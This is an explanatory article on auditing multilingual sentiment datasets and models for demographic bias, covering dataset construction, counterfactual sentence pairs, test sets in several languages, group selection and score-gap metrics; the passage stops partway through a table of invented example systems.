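# Demographic bias audits of multilingual sentiment datasets

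## Sentiment datasets and where demographic bias enters them

Sentiment analysis assigns a text a label or a score for how positive or negative it is. Companies use it to sort customer reviews, researchers to follow public opinion about politicians and events, and online platforms to help decide which posts to take down. Sentiment analysis systems learn from sentiment datasets, which are collections of texts that already have a label, usually positive, negative or neutral. Researchers hold back part of each dataset to test how well the trained system performs.

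Demographic bias is a systematic difference in scores, labels or errors that depends on a person's group rather than the sentiment expressed. An audit is a planned test of a dataset or system for such differences, with stated groups, data and measures. Auditors use "attribute" for a category such as religion, "group" for a division within it such as Hindu or Muslim, and "identity term" for a word or name that signals a group in a sentence.

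### What a dataset contains

A sentiment dataset is essentially a table in which each row holds a text and its label, and usually the text's language and source. Builders collect and label the texts in very different ways.

In *The Multilingual Amazon Reviews Corpus*, Keung, Lu and colleagues (2020) collected product reviews in English, Japanese, German, French, Spanish and Chinese from six of Amazon's national marketplaces. They used each reviewer's rating of one to five stars as the label, so they needed no annotators. They kept only verified purchases, ran a language detector to remove reviews in the wrong language, and dropped any review containing a word that appeared in fewer than 20 other reviews. They also discarded reviews until each star rating made up exactly a fifth of the total. That left 200,000 training reviews per language and another 10,000 for development and testing. Each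 record contains the review, its title, the star rating, the product category, and anonymous IDs for the reviewer and the product, but no field for the reviewer's gender, age, religion or origin.

For *AfriSenti*, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2023) collected more than 110,000 tweets in 14 African languages and dialects, from Amharic to Yorùbá. Twitter's language filter covered only one of the continent's languages, so the team searched by country. Because a search for Lagos returns Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa, Pidgin and English together, they also searched using lists of common words, emotion words and local terms. The tweets had no star ratings to use as sentiment labels, so annotators assigned the labels. For most of the languages, three native speakers labelled each tweet. The team kept the majority label and discarded tweets on which all three disagreed.

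### Four kinds of people

The most obvious way to look for bias is to compare texts by different groups of writers. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) uses more than a million posts whose writers had labelled their own emotions, and reports consistently higher error rates on texts by men than by women.

Bias can also depend on whom a text mentions, which is separate from who wrote it. In *The "Colonial Impulse" of Natural Language Processing*, Das, Guha and colleagues (2024) gave a Bengali sentiment tool two versions of "I talked to elder sister yesterday", one with the word Hindus use for an elder sister and one with the word Muslims use. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Hindu version scored almost exactly 0 and the Muslim version 0.99.

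Annotators interpret texts differently. In *Impact of Annotator Demographics on Sentiment Dataset Labeling*, Ding, You and colleagues (2022) asked more than 1,000 crowdworkers sentiment questions. They found an accuracy difference of more than 4.5% in distinguishing positive from negative sentiment, which they traced to the workers' demographics.

The people who build a dataset also shape it, because they choose the sources, search words and filters. Keung and colleagues, for example, took their Spanish text only from Amazon's marketplace in Spain, so Latin American speakers will barely appear in their corpus. It is much less clear whether the builders' own backgrounds push the scores in a particular direction. Das and colleagues learned the demographics of the developers behind seven Bengali tools. Men alone had built six of the seven, and Bangladeshis had built six. A statistical test showed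 no link between the developers' groups and the groups their tools favoured, but seven tools are too few to settle the question.

In the Amazon corpus, the person who writes a review also labels it. PsyPost's *Researchers discover surprising gender gap in online reviews on a gigantic scale* describes an experiment in which men and women held similar private opinions of some music, but dissatisfied women were more reluctant than dissatisfied men to post a negative review. If Amazon's customers behave the same way, women wrote a smaller share of the one-star reviews than of the five-star ones, and including equal numbers of reviews at each star rating does not correct that difference. This can't be checked from the corpus because it doesn't record reviewers' gender.

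### From dataset to model

Most current sentiment systems learn in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns from a huge quantity of unlabelled text to predict missing words from the words around them. It picks up grammar and meaning, along with any associations the text contains between groups of people and pleasant or unpleasant things. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on labelled examples of one task, such as reviews with their star ratings. The labelled set is tiny compared with the pretraining text, and different people assembled it.

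A multilingual model is pretrained on text in many languages. Developers can fine-tune it in one language and use it in another for which they have no labelled examples, a practice called zero-shot cross-lingual transfer. Keung and colleagues measured how this affected the accuracy of mBERT, a widely used multilingual model. After fine-tuning on English reviews, the model's predictions missed the true rating by an average of 0.43 stars in English and 0.84 stars in Japanese. Fine-tuning on Japanese reviews reduced the Japanese error to 0.52 stars.

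For some languages, the only option is to transfer a model trained on other languages. Muhammad and colleagues had too few tweets in Oromo and Tigrinya to set any aside for training, so they tested models fine-tuned on their other languages. Hausa was the best single source language for both. In a model transferred from Hausa, Hausa annotators' judgements of Hausa tweets affect how a Tigrinya sentence scores. An auditor tracing the source of a biased Tigrinya score may therefore need to examine a dataset in another language.

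### Auditing the data and auditing the model

The most common tool in these audits is the counterfactual pair, two sentences that differ only in the group they signal. *Bias Beyond English* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues, 2023) uses "The conversation with him was irritating" and the same sentence with "her". Both sentences describe an equally irritating conversation, so a system without gender bias should give them the same score. The swapped words must differ only in gender. Replacing "boy" with "woman" would also change age, and replacing it with "lady" would also change the level of formality, so it would be unclear which change had affected the score.

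One pair of sentences with different scores is little evidence of bias, so auditors want thousands. They generate these pairs from templates, which are sentences with blanks for a person and often for an emotion word. A program fills the blanks with every combination of words from a list. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues produced between 3,200 and 4,928 gender pairs in each of four languages: Japanese, Chinese, German and Spanish. The score gap is the difference between a pair's two scores. Later sections cover the formulas that combine many gaps into one figure.

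A sentiment dataset is a table of labelled texts, so it cannot score new pairs of sentences. Researchers who want to audit a dataset with such pairs therefore train a model on it and test the model. This is reasonable, since the dataset is meant for training models, but the result mixes bias from the labelled data with bias from the model's pretraining and whatever the training method adds.

The choice of model can affect bias even when the labelled data stay fixed. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used the Amazon reviews just described to train a simple word-counting classifier with no pretraining and other systems that started from pretrained models. The simple classifier showed more bias overall in every language. In Japanese, its prediction often changed from neutral to very negative when a sentence named a racial minority, while the pretrained model made many smaller changes. This result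 is somewhat surprising, because pretraining uses so much unfiltered text. Part of the explanation may be that a labelled set of ordinary size contains few examples of any given identity term, so a model trained only on that set learns chance associations between the term and sentiment.

The direction of a bias can also change with the model. Das, Guha and Semaan (2025), in *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?*, fine-tuned two models on each of 19 Bengali datasets. With one of those datasets, the first model favoured sentences about women and the second favoured sentences about men, so it would be a mistake to call that dataset biased towards either. Such a test can support a comparison between datasets, because if the same model is fine-tuned on each one under the same settings, the differences between the results come from the datasets, at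 least for that model.

An auditor can instead inspect the dataset directly by counting how often each group appears and with which labels, reading a sample of the texts, comparing the annotators with one another, and checking the documentation for how the builders found their material. This reveals problems that swapping "him" and "her" would miss. Muhammad and colleagues report that annotators often marked Twi tweets as negative because of expressions that can sound offensive out of context. For instance, young people commonly say "gyae gyimii", which literally means "stop fooling", to mean "stop". An annotator who takes the phrase literally will label young people's tweets as more negative than the writers intended, and a model trained on those labels will learn to do the same.

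The records needed to inspect a dataset are often missing. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) points out that most annotated datasets include only the final, aggregated labels, so users cannot see which annotators disagreed with each other. AfriSenti is an exception and includes every individual label. In their 2024 audit of 13 Bengali tools, Das and colleagues found one with no description of its training data. They found no check for identity-related bias in any of the tools' documentation.

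Neither method replaces the other. A skewed count in the data does not show how it will affect a given model. A clean result on counterfactual pairs rules out only the biases that the pairs were designed to find, as Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues warn about their own test.

### What a biased score can do

The best-documented public case is Google's Cloud Natural Language API, released to outside developers in 2016, which scored text from −1 to 1. Google suggested using it to "understand sentiment about your product on social media", according to PinkNews' *Google’s new artificial intelligence bot thinks gay people are bad* (2017). In October 2017 a reporter tested it with simple statements of identity. Motherboard's *Google’s Sentiment Analyzer Thinks Being Gay Is Bad* (2017) reported that "I'm Christian" scored positive, "I'm a Sikh" more positive still, and "I'm a Jew" slightly negative.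 Engadget's *Google's sentiment analysis API is just as biased as humans* (2017) gave scores for sexual orientation: 0 for "I'm straight", −0.2 for "I'm gay" and −0.4 for "I'm homosexual". Google apologised and promised a correction, according to Matsakis's *Google Is Sorry its Sentiment Analyzer is Biased*.

This was a small audit of a model. Matsakis thought biased training data was the likely cause, which is plausible, but scores alone cannot show whether the bias came from the pretraining text, the labelled examples or somewhere else. Motherboard also noted that people's names reliably scored as neutral, so an audit that used only names, as many do, would have missed the bias.

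Scoring "I'm a Jew" as negative is a representational harm. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, use this term for cases where a system shows a group in a less favourable light, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists. Allocational harm is their term for cases where a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between groups. A sentiment score leads to unequal treatment only when someone acts on it, but they argue that unfavourable portrayal is harmful whether or not anyone loses anything by it.

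Researchers have measured representational harm (how systems portray groups) far more often than allocational harm (how people are treated as a result). Of the 146 papers on bias in language technology that Blodgett and colleagues surveyed, 30 gave allocational harm as a motive and only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Gamboa, Feng and Lee reviewed 106 papers on multilingual and non-English models in *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025) and found that all of them dealt only with representational harm. For most languages, then, researchers have argued that biased scores lead to people being harmed but have not yet observed it.

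The argument is fairly strong in product research, because the error directly affects the result. The University of Wolverhampton's *Sentiment analysis software has female gender bias, research reveals* (2018) describes data scientist Mike Thelwall's study of British hotel and restaurant reviews. Women generally expressed sentiment more clearly than men, so the software over-represented their opinions, and a hotel that relied on it would learn less about what its male guests thought.

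Opinion measurement has a similar weakness, which is worst when the mix of writers changes from one sample to the next. In an invented example, a classifier catches 80% of angry posts by women and 70% of angry posts by men, with no false alarms. It is applied to two forums where a fifth of the posts are angry. If women write 90% of the posts in the first forum and 10% in the second, the classifier will report 15.8% anger in the first and 14.2% in the second, although the true rate is the same in both.

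Moderation carries the highest stakes for individuals but has the least direct evidence. Many platforms use sentiment scores as one component of automated moderation. Das and colleagues argue from their audit of Bengali tools that a biased component could misread minority opinions as negative and cause their removal, and that people who expect this may stop posting, but they measured only the scores, not removals. Muhammad and colleagues were concerned instead that those in power would use sentiment analysis to suppress dissent, and they forbid state actors to use AfriSenti without their explicit approval. An audit for demographic bias does not protect against this use, since a tool that is equally accurate for every group is at least as useful to a censor as a biased one.

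## Which groups are measured, and how a test represents them

Before writing counterfactual pairs, an auditor has to decide which groups to compare and which words will represent them. If the sentences signal ethnicity only through first names, the test directly measures how the system treats those names, not how it treats ethnicity in general.

Auditors working outside English have only a few test sets. Besides their gender pairs, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues made pairs for racial minorities or migrants in Japanese, German and Spanish, but they had no suitable source of groups for Chinese. *Mapping the Multilingual Margins* (Câmara, Taneja and colleagues, 2022) adapts an English test set, the Equity Evaluation Corpus, to compare Anglo names with Latino and Arab ones. *Comparing Biases and the Impact of Multilingual Training across Multiple Languages* (Levy, John and colleagues, 2023)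 covers more groups and names each one directly. For Bengali, *Toward Cultural Bias Evaluation Datasets* (Das, Guha and Semaan, 2023) presents the Bengali Identity Bias Evaluation Dataset (BIBED), which supplied the sentences for the 2024 audit of Bengali tools. *Multilingual Holistic Bias* (Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues at Meta, 2023) describes the set with the most languages, Multilingual HolisticBias.

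| Test set | Languages | Attributes and groups | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues | Japanese, Chinese, German, Spanish | Gender: male, female. Race or migration: minorities in Japan and Germany, migrants in Spanish | Gender pairs: 3,340 Japanese, 4,928 Chinese, 3,200 German, 4,240 Spanish. Race or migration pairs: 2,004 Japanese, 5,236 German, 6,360 Spanish |
| Câmara and colleagues | English, Spanish, Arabic | Gender: male, female. Ethnicity: Anglo and Latino, or Anglo and Arab | 8,640 sentences in each of two English sets, 8,460 in Spanish, 8,040 in Arabic |
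| Levy and colleagues | English, Spanish, Italian, Chinese, Hebrew | 2 genders, 5 races, 6 religions, 17 nationalities | 63 templates, 2,232 sentences per language |
| BIBED, by Das and colleagues | Bengali | Gender: female, male. Religion: Hindu, Muslim. Nationality: Bangladeshi, Indian | More than 121,000 sentences |
| Multilingual HolisticBias, by Costa-jussà and colleagues | 50 languages | 118 descriptors on 13 axes, including disability, age, religion, sexual orientation and body type | 20,459 sentences |

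### Gaps in coverage

All five sets can be used to compare men with women, and four include no other gender. None treats caste as an attribute. Disability, age and sexual orientation appear only in Multilingual HolisticBias, which Meta built to test machine translation. An auditor could still run its sentences through a sentiment system, since "I'm a disabled person" expresses no feeling and should score as neutral. This works less well for descriptors such as "alcoholic" or "with a gambling problem", which describe a misfortune, so neutral may not be the right score.

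The sets also differ in which religions they cover. Levy and colleagues include Buddhism, Christianity, Judaism, Islam, atheism and Hinduism. The 12 religious descriptors in Multilingual HolisticBias include Sikh, Zoroastrian and Bahá'í but not Muslim or Hindu. Even with all five sets, nobody could compare Sikhs with Hindus using matching sentences. Levy and colleagues also cover 17 nationalities, but none from Africa or from a country with a Muslim majority.

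Surveys of the wider research on bias in language models show much the same pattern. Of the 106 papers that Gamboa and colleagues reviewed, 92 dealt with gender, although the survey found 24 attributes in total, including caste, disease and criminal record. In 72 papers, the terms used to represent gender covered only men and women, while 18 papers included non-binary people and eight included transgender people. *Sociodemographic Bias in Language Models* (Gupta, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2023) covers 273 papers released before 2024, over 90% of them on English. Its count includes 114 papers on gender, more than the combined total for race (36), ethnicity (24), nationality (18), sexual orientation (12), disability (11) and age (9). Religion and caste are not among the ten types of bias in the count.

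Some of this emphasis is reasonable, because gender affects everyone and most languages have short, common words for men and women that a program can swap. But the tests omit many people. Gamboa and colleagues found no bias tests in Hausa or Javanese, although both are among the 35 most widely spoken languages.

Newer test sets fill some of the gaps. *BanStereoSet* (2024) adds caste, age, region, profession and beauty to the attributes available in Bengali. *IndoBias* (2026) covers four languages of Indonesia, including Javanese, and has more items on ethnicity than on gender. *RupeeBias* (2026), which is in English and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English), uses 87 identity terms from Indian society, including 24 for caste, 12 for religion and 11 for disability. The first two test stereotypes and the third tests economic advice, rather than sentiment analysis, so an auditor of sentiment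 systems could borrow the lists of groups but would have to write new sentences.

### Explicit terms, names and vocabulary

The simplest way to signal a group is to name it. For the explicit part of BIBED, Das and colleagues searched Bengali text, including Wikipedia, classic literature and Human Rights Watch material, for sentences containing a word such as "Hindu" or "woman". They discarded sentences that mentioned more than one identity, then replaced the identity word in each remaining sentence with its counterpart. For example, they changed "Hindu" to "Muslim" in "Panam has always been a Hindu dominated area". This produced 25,396 sentence pairs for gender, 11,724 for religion and 13,528 for nationality.

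An explicit identity term makes clear which group a sentence is about, but it has its own associations. Google's system scored "I'm homosexual" lower than "I'm gay", so the estimated bias against the same people would depend on which word a test used. Bengali has two common words for Muslim and two for woman, and Das and colleagues chose between such synonyms at random when replacing terms. Swapping terms in real sentences can also make a true statement false or unlikely. The altered sentence about Panam may get a different score partly because similar sentences are rare in a model's training data.

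Explicit terms can also make a sentence sound unnatural, since people seldom state someone's religion or race unless it matters. Names avoid this problem: "Latoya feels excited" and "Amanda feels excited" are both ordinary sentences, but readers in the United States will usually assume that Latoya is a Black woman and Amanda is a white woman. The method comes from labour economics, where researchers in a well-known experiment sent employers matching résumés under different names.

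A name carries several signals at once. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six language models fill blanks in sentences by choosing between pairs of first names. Across 300,000 responses, the models more often chose names that were white, older, popular and less stereotypically male. Gender had the largest effect and race the smallest, with age and popularity in between. If the same holds for sentiment systems, a test that pairs common white names with rarer Black ones could report racial bias when the system is mostly responding to how common the names are.

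Names also suggest social class. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), researchers asked several language models what social status they associated with the names in a racial bias test. The share of Black-coded names placed in a lower status group ranged from none to 93% across models, and no model placed any white-coded name there. These answers are imperfect evidence of how people perceive the names, because they may reflect the bias being tested, but they do show that race and class are hard to separate using names alone. An auditor would need a list of Black and white names with equal perceived status, which is harder to compile.

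Bengali surnames also indicate caste. Das and colleagues began with a list of Hindu and Muslim names from a 1972 study and noticed that it over-represented surnames of dominant castes, such as Bannerjee and Chatterjee. A test using that list would have compared privileged Hindus with Muslims in general. The researchers added surnames such as Das and Barman from government lists of underprivileged castes, and more recent first names from a Bangladeshi university's published admission results. The first author sorted the recent names by gender and religion based on his own experience of Bengali communities.

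Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, discuss ethical problems as well as these validity problems. Using names to stand for groups can harm people and be culturally insensitive. BIBED raised a more immediate privacy issue because its recent names belonged to real applicants. Das and colleagues randomly recombined first, middle and last names to address this.

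A writer's word choice can also indicate the writer's group, even when the sentence mentions no one. Bengali has two everyday words for water, *jol* and *pani*. BIBED contains 8,834 pairs of sentences that differ in words of this kind, including two versions of "Water ran out". A score gap between those two versions concerns the writer's presumed identity, whereas a gap between sentences with different names concerns the person named. Words for relatives can indicate the group of both people. The Muslim word for an elder sister, which the 2024 audit used, suggests the religion of the sister and of the person speaking of her.

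It is often unclear which group such vocabulary represents. The 1972 study attributed *jol* to Hindus and *pani* to Muslims, while a 2016 study attributed them to Indians and Bangladeshis. Das and colleagues used the words to represent nationality, but recognised that nationality and religion overlap, because more than 91% of people in Bangladesh are Muslim. Their choice is defensible, but it leaves the test with no words specific to Bangladeshi Hindus or Indian Bengali Muslims. A gap in scores between *jol* and *pani* could reflect nationality, religion or how often each word occurred in the training data.

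The kind of signal a test uses to represent a group can change an audit's conclusion. In the 2024 audit, Das and colleagues found that Bengali tools often gave a national identity a more negative score when a sentence stated it than when vocabulary implied it. Broader evidence comes from language models that answer questions. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which different signals for the same group changed the models' responses in only partly overlapping ways. Both the size and the direction of the apparent bias depended on the signal. A test with one kind of signal therefore supports a claim about that signal, and an auditor needs at least two kinds to make a claim about the group.

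### Why a translated test can fail

Grammar is the first obstacle to translating an English test set into another language. "He is angry" and "she is angry" differ in one word, but in Spanish the adjective also has to agree with the person, giving "él está enfadado" and "ella está enfadada". A classifier that counts words treats *enfadado* and *enfadada* as unrelated, and learns a separate weight for each from the reviews that contain it. The score gap between the two sentences then combines the effect of the pronoun with the effect of the adjective.

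Some templates avoid this. In "La conversación con él fue irritante" the adjective describes the conversation, so replacing *él* with *ella* changes nothing else. Where agreement is unavoidable, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues gave their Spanish templates masculine and feminine forms. A difference between the scores for *enfadado* and *enfadada* is arguably itself gender bias, since anyone who writes about an angry woman in Spanish has to use the feminine form. But the Spanish figure then includes the effect of the adjective's ending, which the English figure does not, so comparing their sizes is risky.

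In German, an adjective after the verb stays the same for men and women, as in "er ist wütend" and "sie ist wütend", but pronouns and nouns change with their role in the sentence. After *mit* ("with"), *er* becomes *ihm* and *sie* becomes *ihr*, while *der Türke* ("the Turkish man") becomes *dem Türken*. A program that inserted the dictionary forms would produce ungrammatical German, and the score gap would then include the system's response to the errors. Each blank in a German template therefore has to specify a grammatical case.

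Finnish has the opposite problem. In an example from Gamboa and colleagues, "He was timid" and "She was timid" both become "Hän oli arka", which leaves no pair to compare. Researchers have either dropped such sentences or replaced the pronouns with names or with words such as "man", which brings back the weaknesses of those signals.

Dropping sentences in which the group can't be swapped cleanly can shrink a test considerably. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) started from 304 stereotypes in a 16-language collection and kept only those in which the group came before the description and could be changed without altering the description. "Working women can't be good mothers" failed because a version about men would also need "fathers". This left 194 stereotypes in English, 186 in Russian, 166 in Spanish and 158 in Chinese. *EuroGEST* (2025), a set of gender stereotypes in European languages,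 similarly excluded sentences whose masculine and feminine versions differed by more than two letters in one word. Such filters keep the paired sentences closely matched, but the sentences that remain may not be typical of how people in that language express prejudice.

Grammatical gender can sometimes help reveal bias in translation systems. *Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders* (2023) has a system translate English sentences that don't specify the speaker's gender, such as "I am emotional", into Slovak. The system must choose between the masculine "Som emotívny" and the feminine "Som emotívna", and its choices over many sentences show which traits it associates with women. A sentiment system only receives text, so an auditor has to supply both versions.

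Levy and colleagues wanted matching sentences in five languages, three of which require a gender for the person described. They rewrote the English templates to state the gender, as in "Everyone hates Jewish women" and the same sentence about men. This gave professional translators and separate native-speaker checkers unambiguous, equivalent sentences to work from, and it made comparisons of religions and races fairer across languages. But it also made every person in the test explicitly a man or a woman, whatever the attribute under study, which excluded non-binary people.

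Costa-jussà and colleagues concluded that templates would not work across 50 languages, because a blank that accepts any word in English may have no equivalent in another language. Instead, they had linguists translate 325 complete English sentences, with separate versions for each grammatical gender where a language required them. Fifteen of the languages, including Turkish, Japanese and Swahili, needed only one version of each sentence. Translating whole sentences is slower than filling blanks by program, but it avoids forcing English sentence structure on other languages.

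Emotion words also don't always have distinct translations. When volunteers translated them for Câmara and colleagues, two English words sometimes had the same equivalent in Spanish or Arabic, so the Spanish set has 180 fewer sentences than the English set, and the Arabic set has 600 fewer.

### Majorities and local categories

When a test compares a minority with a majority, naming the majority can sound unnatural. People in Germany rarely mention that someone is German, so a test sentence about "the German" would sound odd. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues therefore usually left the privileged group unnamed. Their German sentence pairs compare a conversation with *dem Türken* ("the Turkish man") to one with *ihm* ("him").

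Both sentences are natural, but they differ in more than ethnicity. One uses a pronoun, and the other uses a noun that names a nationality. A system that gave lower scores to every sentence containing a nationality would appear biased against Turkish people in particular. Adding a third version with *dem Dänen* ("the Danish man") would help. If the Danish and Turkish versions both score lower than the "him" version by the same amount, the system is reacting to the mention of a foreigner, which is a different finding but may still be worth reporting. Levy and colleagues took the opposite approach and named every group, including white people and Christians. This makes their comparisons more even but produces some sentences that few people would write.

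Demographic categories designed for one country may not suit another. Levy and colleagues' five races are White, Hispanic, Black, Asian and African American, a list that reflects life in the United States. "Hispanic" covers most of the people likely to read a test sentence in Spanish. In Japan, Okinawans come from islands that were a separate kingdom until the nineteenth century, and they have long faced discrimination from other Japanese. The American list puts both groups under "Asian", so a test based on it could not detect any difference in how a system treats them. For Germany, an auditor needs categories for immigrants and their descendants, which do not correspond to American races either.

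Researchers elsewhere have changed the attributes to fit their own societies. Gamboa and colleagues report that teams in Sweden and South Korea merged race with ethnicity and nationality. Indian teams added caste, a Chinese team added household registration, and a Korean team added pregnancy, marital status and family structure. Stereotypes about the same attribute can also differ between countries. An American test links drug use with poverty, whereas Korean researchers found that people in their country associate it with the upper classes. A faithful Korean translation would therefore test for the American stereotype instead of the Korean one.

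Machine translation cannot adapt a test's stereotypes to another culture. *How Different Is Stereotypical Bias Across Languages?* (2023) used Amazon's translation service to convert an English stereotype collection into German, French, Spanish and Turkish, then checked the punctuation and the position of the blank in each sentence. Those checks catch malformed sentences but would miss a grammatical Turkish sentence about a prejudice found only in America.

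### How groups are chosen, and what another would cost

The choice of groups depends heavily on which lists already exist, though ideally an auditor would choose the groups most likely to suffer from biased scores. Levy and colleagues adapted English templates from a study covering seven attributes, kept gender, race, religion and nationality, and left out age, disability and sexual orientation. Costa-jussà and colleagues selected their 118 descriptors from almost 600. They chose 44 that had produced the most toxic output in a translation system, 45 that the system had translated inconsistently, and 29 at random. The list includes Rastafarians but not Muslims because the descriptors were selected this way, which is a sensible method for finding faults in translation.

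Researchers also reuse name lists from earlier projects. Câmara and colleagues took the Anglo names for their Arabic comparison from a 2017 study, which had taken them from a 1998 psychology experiment. Their male Arab names came from research on attitudes to Arab Muslims. That research had no female names, so Câmara and colleagues used the website BabyCenter's list of the ten most popular names for baby girls in the Arab world. Any difference between Arab men and women in this test may therefore partly reflect the difference between names researchers picked for an experiment and names parents currently like.

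Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues got their Spanish migrant names even less directly, from an earlier dataset by the same lead author. That dataset relied on a 2013 article in a Chilean journal about the prestige and stigma that 40 highly educated people attached to 60 first names, so the list reflected class from the start. It is also unclear how well the names represent migrants in Spain, where the team's training reviews came from.

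Official categories offer a firmer basis for choosing groups, though they have limits too. For their German and Japanese groups, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues consulted census data, campaign groups and social research, including a report from Germany's anti-discrimination agency. *RupeeBias* takes its disability terms from an Indian statute. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) criticises existing research for choosing groups that are too broad, often without justification. It then selects Buddhism, Christianity, Hinduism, Islam and Judaism, which it describes as the five most widespread religions by membership. The world has more Sikhs than Jews, so familiarity seems to have influenced the selection.

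Tests can also omit groups because they are small. BIBED covers Hindus and Muslims, who make up about 99% of Bengalis, but omits Buddhists and Christians, who make up about 1%. It also leaves out *hijra*, a gender identity in South Asia outside the categories of man and woman. Das and colleagues acknowledge both omissions. Excluding small groups is understandable in a first dataset, but a group that is small everywhere will be left out of every test that does the same.

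The amount of work needed to add a group depends on the test's design. In Levy and colleagues' test, a seventh religion would require 114 new English sentences, a male and a female version of each of 57 templates. Translating them into the other four languages would add 456 sentences, and other native speakers would have to check every translation. In Multilingual HolisticBias, each descriptor accounts for about 173 sentences on average. Reviewers from a different company checked the translators' work, and the linguists had to consult dictionaries and encyclopedias rather than rely on their own experience, which might be biased.

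Templates that a program can fill are much quicker to produce. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues spent about a week planning the translation with native speakers, and translating took around four hours per dataset. In the part of BIBED that uses names and family terms, each religion has 40 names and ten words for relatives. Filling 12 templates with a similar list of 50 for Bengali Buddhists would generate another 600 sentences almost at once.

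Compiling that list is harder, because somebody has to know which names and family terms Bengali Buddhists use, and which of them also suggest a region or class. A single native speaker may not be enough. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues warn that their translators came from Spain and mainland China, so the sentences may not suit Latin American Spanish or Chinese written in traditional characters. For 65 of the 124 bias tests that Gamboa and colleagues examined, the developers involved people from the culture concerned but did not document the cultural problems they met or how they solved them. The next team to work in the same language would have to discover those problems again.

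## How the size of a bias is calculated

Many audits of sentiment systems calculate bias with a method that goes back to the Equity Evaluation Corpus, a set of 8,640 short English sentences. *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) introduced the corpus to compare how systems score sentences about men versus women, and sentences with African American versus European American names. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues and Câmara and colleagues both adapted its templates.

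### From a template to a result

One of the templates is "The conversation with [person] was [emotion word]". The person can be any of 40 first names, ten for each combination of race and gender, or any of 20 phrases, which come in pairs such as "my mom" and "my dad". The emotion word is one of 20, with five each for anger, fear, joy and sadness. Filling both blanks in every possible way gives 60 × 20 = 1,200 sentences. Seven templates have a blank for an emotion word and four do not ("I saw [person] in the market"), so the corpus has 7 × 1,200 + 4 × 60 = 8,640 sentences.

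Kiritchenko and Mohammad used the corpus as a second test set in a 2018 competition in which teams built systems to measure emotion in tweets. Fifty teams submitted 219 systems, each giving scores from 0 to 1. Of these systems, 36 predicted how positive the writer felt, and the others predicted the strength of anger, fear, joy or sadness. The organisers told the teams to run their systems on the second test set but not where it came from or what it was for, so no team could prepare for a bias test.

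To measure gender bias, the researchers took the score for "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking" and subtracted the score for the same sentence with "my dad". They did this for all ten pairs of phrases. First names don't come in pairs, so they compared the average score across all the female names with the average across all the male names. That made 11 comparisons for each of the 144 combinations of template and emotion word, or 1,584 in total. For race they had only names, which gave one comparison of averages per combination, or 144 in total. Averaging over 20 names keeps one unusual name from skewing the result, but it doesn't remove the effect of anything the names have in common, such as an association with social class.

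Most systems showed bias. Of the 36 that predicted positive feeling, 31 had a statistically significant gender difference. Of those, 22 gave higher scores to sentences about women and nine to sentences about men. Thirty-three of the 36 had a significant race difference, and 29 of those gave higher scores to sentences with European American names. Most systems that predicted anger, fear or sadness gave higher scores to sentences with African American names. A simple word-counting system trained only on the competition's labelled tweets also showed a small bias, so the tweets were probably one source of the bias.

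In the systems with a significant bias, the average difference was at most 0.03, or 3% of the scale, although the largest for any single pair was 0.34. Kiritchenko and Mohammad averaged the differences in each direction separately, so the 3% figure is not an average over all the pairs. In the 22 systems that favoured women, the average difference was +0.023 over the pairs in which the woman's sentence scored higher, and −0.013 over the pairs in which it scored lower. An average over all the pairs would be smaller than 0.023, because the negative differences would offset some of the positive ones.

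### The mean score gap and what it hides

The most common summary of a test is the average over all pairs:

mean score gap = (1/N) × Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)

N is the number of pairs. In pair i, aᵢ is the score of the sentence about a man or a member of the majority, and bᵢ is the score of the matching sentence about a woman or a member of a minority. Σ means adding up the differences for all pairs. A positive result means the system gives women or the minority lower scores on average. *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez, 2023) applies the formula to scores from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), so the mean gap can range from −4 to 4.

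Suppose a test has two pairs, and a system scores them (4, 1) and (1, 4). The gaps are 3 and −3, so the mean gap is 0, even though the score changed by three points each time the gender changed. The mean absolute gap, which ignores the minus signs, is 3.

Gaps cancelled in this way in the 2018 competition. Twelve of the systems that predicted joy had no significant gender bias, but their differences averaged 0.048 in one direction and −0.049 in the other. In the 25 joy systems that significantly favoured women, the averages were 0.024 and −0.016. The systems that passed the test were at least twice as sensitive to a change of gender as many that failed it. Most of the systems that passed also performed poorly on ordinary tweets, so they were probably erratic rather than fair.

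The mean absolute gap can never be negative, so random variation in the scores inflates it. A system might change its score when "my dad" becomes "my uncle", even though both are male. An auditor can measure that change and count as gender bias only the amount by which the change from "my dad" to "my mom" is larger.

In their 2025 audit of Bengali models, Das and colleagues suspected that positive and negative score differences were cancelling out. One model labelled Muslim sentences positive more often than Hindu ones in eight of ten parts of the test data, yet its combined score difference for religion was among the lowest in the study. They suggested adding up absolute differences instead. Cancellation could explain the low combined difference, but so could a tiny difference that nearly always favoured the same group. The published figures are also hard to interpret. Some exceed 100 although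 no pair can differ by more than 1, so they must be totals rather than averages per pair, and a total grows with the number of pairs in the test.

Even when all the gaps point in the same direction, an average can describe very different systems. On the five-point scale, 3% of the range is 0.12 points. Each of these three invented systems has exactly that mean gap over 100 pairs:

| System | Pairs whose scores differ | Mean gap | Mean absolute gap | Standard deviation of the gaps |
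|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 lower by one point for the minority | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| B | 3 lower by four points for the minority | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.68 |
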